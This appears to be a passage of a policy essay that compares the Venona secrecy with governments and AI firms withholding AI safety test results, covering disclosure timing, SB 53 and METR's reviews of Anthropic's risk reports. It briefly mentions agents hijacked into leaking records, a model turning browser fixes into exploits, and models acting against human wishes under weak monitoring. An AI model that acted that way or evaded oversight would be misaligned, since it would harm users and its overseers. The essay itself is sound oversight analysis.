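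Historians also lost the chance to question witnesses. Someone who was 30 in 1944 was 81 when NSA released the first translations. By the 1980s, according to Haynes and Klehr, perhaps most academic historians had concluded that Soviet espionage in America had been minor. Haynes and Klehr disagreed with that conclusion, so their description of the debate may be one-sided, but they are right that the hundreds of books on the subject could not use the best evidence. After the Soviet Union fell, American historians had to search Moscow's archives to learn what had happened in Washington. Moynihan called this absurd and pointed out that somebody might have planted forgeries there.

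Secrecy did far more damage before 1980 than after, but there were also much better reasons for it. Moynihan quotes Benson and Warner's judgement that the earlier secrecy had a "political and social price" but was "not illogical" while the United States was fighting in Korea and feared war with the Soviet Union. After 1980, there was little to justify keeping Venona secret.

### Who needs the findings about AI

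Several members of Congress complained in 2026 about what the administration was keeping from them. On 5 August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers were attacking an "ad-hoc" strategy while officials and companies worked on secret safety measures. In September, Todd Young, a Republican senator from Indiana, pressed the White House for more oversight and warned that attackers using AI could target hospitals and electric grids (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). In October, two Democratic senators asked how far the industry had influenced the unpublished testing framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

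These complaints are mostly about rules and oversight, and only Budd and Khanna specifically asked for CAISI's findings. But legislators need findings to write good rules. Suppose a bill requires extra security for any model that can break into a company network on its own. Without test results, its sponsors cannot tell whether the bill would cover one model or thirty. Even if officials brief members of Congress in secret, the members cannot quote a classified score in a public debate or use it to persuade voters.

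Better information might not have led to a law. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported in mid-September that some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. Two weeks later, Speaker Mike Johnson met AI executives at the White House and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The Democrats were already willing to act without the findings, which might not have changed Johnson's mind.

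Officials who buy AI systems have a more practical need for these findings. CAISI warned in its 2025 evaluation that attackers could hijack agents built on a DeepSeek model far more easily than agents built on American models. A city government choosing an agent to handle its email could use that warning. If CAISI has found the same weakness in a newer model and not published it, the city may buy that model. Few city employees have security clearances, so a classified warning would not reach most of them.

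A finding is useful to people who defend computer networks if it changes what they do. Suppose keeping a hospital's computers up to date costs $200,000 a year and would prevent a break-in that costs $4 million. If the chance of a break-in is 2 percent a year, the expected loss is $80,000 and the updates are not worth the money. If new AI models have raised the chance to 8 percent, the expected loss is $320,000 and the updates are worth buying. A hospital that still believes the old figure will skip them and lose, on average, $120,000 a year more than it would by paying for them. Across 500 such hospitals, that comes to $60 million a year.

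After an attack, managers at a hospital in this example would know about the criminal and the old computer, but not about the test result in a government file. This makes the harm from withholding hard to measure, and no one seems to have publicly traced a real attack to a withheld American finding yet. The harm from publishing is easier to see, because an attacker might cite the report, so officials who weigh only the harms they can see will withhold too much.

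A large bank can hire experts to test a model before trusting it with customers' accounts, but ordinary users, such as families and small shops, cannot. They depend on the developer, which has a product to sell, or on a public body. ABC News describes the American body as a "tiny" division without a permanent leader.

Other testers can fill part of the gap. Britain's AI Security Institute and some developers and independent evaluators still publish their findings, so the public is much better informed about AI than it was about Soviet espionage in 1950. Withholding does the most damage when the findings depend on access that only the government has, such as to a version of a model without safeguards or to experts with classified knowledge of weapons, but officials also have the best reasons to protect those findings.

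### The alarm of September 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, reported that public attention to AI risk surged. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but judged current models to be low-risk.

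In 1948 Americans had to decide whether to believe Chambers and Bentley, who were describing from memory the Soviet spy networks they had left. In 2026 they faced a similar decision about someone who had left an AI company. In both cases the government held relevant documents or test results that the public could not see. Without that evidence, people tend to judge the speaker, and a listener who distrusts him may reject everything he says. Many liberals did this in the 1950s, when McCarthy's false charges made them doubt the true ones as well.

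But the telegrams could confirm much of what Bentley said, because she was describing events that had already happened. No test of a current model can confirm or refute a forecast about extinction. Coxon's charge that companies were acting irresponsibly depends on their conduct as well as their models' abilities. Publishing CAISI's results would have helped with the narrower question of what the models of September 2026 could do. That question matters because someone can think today's models fairly safe and still be very worried about later ones, as Hubinger's two judgements show. With the test results, the public could have discussed the present danger on the evidence and argued separately about the future.

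Publishing more findings might also have increased the alarm. A report that a model can break into company networks would frighten some readers, and politicians could exaggerate it, as they would probably have exaggerated the telegrams. But an exaggeration of a published score is easier to correct than an exaggerated rumour, because anyone can look up the score.

### A product in daily use

The largest difference between the two cases is that Venona's secrecy after 1980 concerned past events, whereas an AI finding may concern a product people are using today. A historian who was wrong about the Rosenbergs in 1985 could correct the next edition of the book, but a clinic cannot make its patients' records private again once an attacker has tricked its AI agent into sending them out.

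Delaying a warning therefore does the most harm soon after a model's release. If a model stays on the market for six months, a warning after one month can protect its users for the remaining five. Attackers can use the model during those months too, so a careless report also does the most harm early on. After the developer withdraws the model, both the benefit and the danger of publishing fall, and the finding is mainly of historical interest, as most of Venona was by 1980. Open-weight models are an exception, because people can keep running their copies for years.

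## Deciding what to release and when

When NSA closed Venona on 1 October 1980, it seems not to have decided when to release the translations. Officials can end secrecy on a fixed date, after a particular event, when a request forces them to review it, or in parts. American rules now provide for all four, and each would have affected Venona differently had it applied in 1980.

### A fixed date

On 17 April 1995, a month before John Deutch asked about Venona, President Clinton signed *Executive Order 12958* (Federal Register, 1995). It introduced automatic declassification after 25 years, which President Obama's 2009 order kept. The 1982 order it replaced had no such rule. The Department of Justice explained that the change altered agencies' incentives, because declassifying a record had often cost more than leaving it secret, and now agencies would have to spend more to keep it secret.

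All the Venona telegrams were more than 30 years old by 1980, but the 25 years run from the date of each record, and each new translation was a new record. A translation issued in 1952 would have been due for release in 1977. The 1979 translation of the message about ZVENO, the agent who may have been William Weisband, would have stayed secret until 2004. Readers would have got the early drafts, with the most gaps and mistakes, years before the corrected texts. Any final version that analysts issued after 1971 would have come out later than it actually did.

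NSA could also have claimed an exemption for cryptology, and in 1980 it would almost certainly have claimed one for the whole collection. But someone would have had to make and defend that claim, and nobody at NSA seems to have done so before the requests of 1993.

Release deadlines tend to slip. Under a 1972 order, documents at least 30 years old would automatically become public after December 1975 unless the department head personally certified that release would harm national security or put someone's life at risk. According to an internal NSA article, the agency had perhaps 10 to 20 million records to review and could not finish in time, so Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld extended its deadline to December 1980. The new deadline fell two months after Venona closed. The review group started with two part-timers, grew by rehiring retired code-breakers, and worked first on German and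 Japanese messages because the public was most interested in those.

The 1995 rule had the same problem. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Revisions to Executive Order 12958 on Classified National Security Information* reports that a new order in March 2003 gave agencies another three and a half years to clear their backlogs. *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back* (David, 2007) judged the results mixed, although agencies were finally reviewing records that had sat in vaults for years and declassifying a fairly large share of them. One NSA index of released records lists about 1.3 million pages, none from after the Second World War.

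### An event

Under the 1995 order, officials who classify something must also try to name a date or event, no more than ten years away, that will end the secrecy. If they can't, it ends after ten years. They may exempt several kinds of information from this limit, including code-breaking and anything that would help someone develop weapons of mass destruction.

NSA could have tied Venona's release to the end of the programme. The translations would then have come out in October 1980, too early for the messages with promising unidentified covernames. The end of the Soviet Union would have been a better event to choose and would have opened the collection in December 1991, three and a half years before the first release. But few officials in 1980 would have thought of it, and the ten-year limit would have run out first, in October 1990.

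An event works best as a trigger for release if outsiders can see that it has happened. William Crowell's condition for releasing Venona was that the need to protect sources and methods had diminished, which left the decision with the people keeping the secret. AI offers more definite events, such as a developer repairing a weakness or withdrawing a model, or someone releasing an open-weight model that gets the same score as the one tested.

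### A request that forces review

FOIA already applied in 1980, so much of the answer in this case comes from what actually happened. NSA's internal article says that requests for wartime records arrived after a retired British officer, F. W. Winterbotham, published *The Ultra Secret* in 1974. David Martin's book on the Soviet cables could have had the same effect in 1980, but the first known requests for Venona came 13 years later. If someone had filed a request on the day the programme closed, and NSA had taken the 23 months it later took with Sanho Tree's request, the first translations would have appeared in September 1982. NSA would more likely have refused and won in court, because the Soviet Union was still its main target.

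Someone has to know what to ask for before making a request, and every agency with a stake in the record may then have to review the request. The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy blamed these multiple reviews for much of the delay in declassification and recommended a national centre to coordinate them. Twenty-three months is far too long for AI findings. Requests still help check whether officials follow their own rules, as the suit over the White House's testing framework shows.

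### Release in parts

FOIA requires agencies to release the parts of a record that can be separated from the exempt parts, and the 1995 order requires officials to mark which parts of a document are classified. If only a small part of a document is classified, that part should go in a classified addendum whenever practicable. In 1980 such a rule could have led NSA to separate the translations from the worksheets, as it eventually did, and the American cases from the British ones. This would have left much less work for whoever reviewed the collection later. It would not have released anything by itself, because marking a paragraph "unclassified" does not oblige anyone to publish it.

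An addendum suits AI tests well. Testers can publish the conclusion and the score, and keep the test items and the elicitation method in the secret addendum. But they have to be careful about what a reader can work out from the public part. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the research group's findings, describes an October 2026 experiment on security fixes for the Firefox browser. The fixes were visible in Firefox's public code but had not yet reached users. An open-weight model, GLM-5.3, turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Before releasing a public report, testers should therefore check what a current model can reconstruct from it.

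### How long an AI finding is worth hiding

Keeping a finding about a closed model secret is much less useful once people can download a model with the same ability. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from about three months in October 2025. The gap on its index of overall capability was eight points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer in hacking. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its hacking index, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

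The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. A likely reason is that developers tune their models to the public tests, deliberately or not. The private tests probably better indicate what an attacker could do with a downloaded model.

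Secrecy about what the best closed model can do may therefore be useful for four to ten months, depending on the ability and the test. NSA waited nearly eight months for GCHQ to answer one letter about Venona, long enough for a finding about a model's hacking ability to go out of date.

Defenders also have only those months to prepare. If a hospital needs three months to replace an old computer system, and attackers will be able to download a capable model in six, the hospital needs the warning within three months. An official who waits until the open-weight model appears will tell attackers nothing new, but will warn the hospital too late.

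These figures are averages and could mislead in a particular case. None of them measures how well a model can coach a novice through making a pathogen. Developers of open-weight models might lengthen the delay by removing dangerous biology from their training data, or they might stop releasing their best models. Officials should measure the delay for the ability in question rather than rely on a general figure.

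### Weighing harm against benefit

The formula for protecting sources and methods becomes simpler here, because adversaries will know a finding once it is public. The harm of release is then the chance that they do not already know it, multiplied by the loss if they learn it. With *q* for the chance that they know already, and with the loss *L* and the benefit *B* now counted by the month, officials should release the finding once

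(1 − *q*) × *L* < *B*.

Making the same comparison month by month shows when to release as well as whether to. Another month of secrecy is worthwhile as long as the harm of release is larger than the benefit, but each month after the benefit becomes larger is a net loss.

Suppose testers recruit 200 novices for a proxy task, a harmless laboratory job that requires many of the same skills as making a pathogen. Twenty of the 100 who have only the internet succeed, compared with 45 of the 100 who also have an AI model. The model has raised the success rate by 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12.5 points, so it almost certainly helps. It runs on its developer's computers, and no open-weight model can yet give the same help.

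The testers' record has a conclusion ("this model gives novices substantial help"), the score, the test items and the elicitation method. The table gives each part values in arbitrary points. The chance that adversaries do not know a part is assumed to halve every few months, as they experiment and other models catch up. If each halving takes *h* months and the harm at the start is *H*, the release date is *h* × log₂(*H*/*B*) months after the test. If *H* is smaller than *B*, the testers should publish at once. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured such values for a real finding.

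| Part of the record | Chance adversaries do not know | Monthly loss if they learn | Monthly harm at the start | Monthly benefit | Months for the harm to halve | Release after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | 50% | 8 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 0 months |
| Score | 80% | 20 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 months |
| Elicitation method | 80% | 80 | 64 | 4 | 4 | 16 months |
| Test items | 100% | 24 | 24 | 3 | 12 | 36 months |

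Releasing the conclusion that a model has a dangerous capability does little harm, because many people already suspect it and an attacker can't do much with it while the developer controls access to the model. The score might persuade an attacker that the model is worth the effort, but outside scientists need it to check the conclusion. The elicitation method could help someone get the same results from the model. The test items can stay secret for a long time because nobody else can rediscover the exact questions, and publishing them would spoil the test for later models.

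If the testers treat the record as a single document, the harm of releasing it starts at 108 points a month, against a benefit of 25, and falls below the benefit after about 11 months. Releasing it then would give the public the conclusion 11 months late and attackers the elicitation method five months too early, so splitting the record is better for both safety and openness.

Mistakes in the estimates have a fairly small effect on how long the testers should wait. Doubling the loss from publishing the score adds four months to the wait. Even if the loss from publishing the conclusion were five times as large, the testers should wait only four months to publish it. Two officials who strongly disagree about the danger may therefore disagree about the date by less than a year. This holds only if the harm from publishing falls over time. If the record contained a method for making a pathogen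 without the model's help, and no vaccine was on the way, the harm might hardly fall, and the testers might have to keep that part of the record secret indefinitely.

An event can also justify publishing earlier than scheduled. If the developer retrains the model after two months so that the elicitation method no longer works on it or on similar models, the testers can publish the method then instead of waiting until month 16.

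### California's SB 53

California has written some of these choices into law. SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires major AI developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to summarise their assessments of those risks when they release a new model. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Developers may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing, which historians of Soviet espionage did not know in 1979.

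The law gives the public much less information about accidents. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law's text, as published by Counsel Stack, exempts these reports from public records requests. It also exempts reports from employees and companies' assessments of the risks from models they use internally. State officials may pass reports to legislators, the governor or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) noted that even legislators may get copies with the trade secrets removed.

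The public will get a yearly summary that combines and anonymises the incidents. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027. An incident on the following day might not appear in a summary until January 2028, by which time the model involved could be several generations old. A dangerous test result may never appear there, because it need not have harmed anyone. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation if they report a danger.

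SB 53 appears to still be in force, since the state's official list shows its yearly reports as due until 2038. Its future is less certain, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override SB 53 with a federal law.

### Reviewers who see the withheld material

Under SB 53, the developer chooses what to redact, and readers have only the developer's description of what is missing. Anthropic has gone further by letting METR, the non-profit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, read material that the company withholds from the public. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against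 human wishes. The reviewers had the internal version of the report.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because its safeguards or training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers could not see these examples, but they learned that the examples reflected poorly on the monitoring.

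Anthropic had the right to redact or veto this review. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but the public might never have learned of a veto. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. The company explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive.

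The results appeared in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could still redact material, but METR could now disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on what was removed. METR reported that they did. It published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Deeper access had given METR more to withhold, and it added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

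Saying only that a model is below a threshold can hide how close it is, so testers should publish the score and its uncertainty as soon as they safely can. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), for example, Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. The private report gave a central estimate just below a factor of two, which was more likely too high than too low, although a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

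Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that verdicts like these are not enough. She wants outside scientists to be able to read the evidence and form their own views, because otherwise nobody can tell a good evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. She adds that AI companies learn about each other's safety methods mostly from public documents, since sharing them privately is legally and socially difficult. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable.

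Her argument is strongest against redactions for commercial reasons, which protect a company and may deprive others of useful safety methods. It is weaker against redacting a working elicitation method, where a reviewer's description may be the most that anyone can safely publish. Even then, it helps to state whether the redacted information was important to the conclusions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that none had been, except where the report noted it. Government testers could make the same kind of statement about a classified addendum without revealing its contents.

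### Secret review by courts and committees

METR sees only what a company agrees to show it, whereas a court or a congressional committee can demand documents. The case for such review appears in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The Use of Classified Information in Litigation* (1978), which records hearings under Senator Joe Biden on prosecutions that would expose secrets. His staff had examined more than 40 cases and knew of no formal way to weigh the risk of further disclosure against the benefit of prosecuting. They thought officials had created an unnecessary impasse in some cases, for instance to spare a senior colleague embarrassment. Senator James Pearson argued that the public needs accountable people to judge secrets on its behalf because it cannot see them.

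Congress dealt with part of the problem in October 1980, two weeks after Venona closed, by passing the Classified Information Procedures Act. The Act lets a judge examine secret evidence privately and approve a summary to replace it, if the defendant can still get a fair trial. That would have eased Alan Belmont's fear of exposing the code-breaking in court, though not his worry about hearsay. Judges in FOIA cases can also read disputed records in private, and the 60 pages that the White House withheld in October would take a judge an afternoon.

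But judges usually defer to officials' predictions about damage to national security, and they can rule only on cases that someone brings. Committees can start their own inquiries, but only into matters they know about. Senator Moynihan was a member of the Senate intelligence committee in 1978, while NSA's analysts were still working on Venona. If History News Network is right, he first learned of the project more than 15 years later, as chairman of the secrecy commission. Members who do learn a secret can't discuss it with voters. The resolution that created the committee lets the full Senate vote to publish a secret over the president's objection, but senators have been very reluctant to use that power.

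An independent board with the power to order releases might do better. In 1992 Congress created one for the records of President Kennedy's assassination. Its members came from outside the government, and the president could override their decisions. Walter (1995) assured the board in *New executive order on national security classification* that Clinton's order would not directly affect its work, because the board's own law favoured release far more strongly. A board for AI findings would need experts in biology and computer security, and the right to see test results without waiting for a complaint. The Kennedy board worked for about four years, but an AI board would have to decide within weeks, because a finding about hacking may be worth hiding for only six or seven months.
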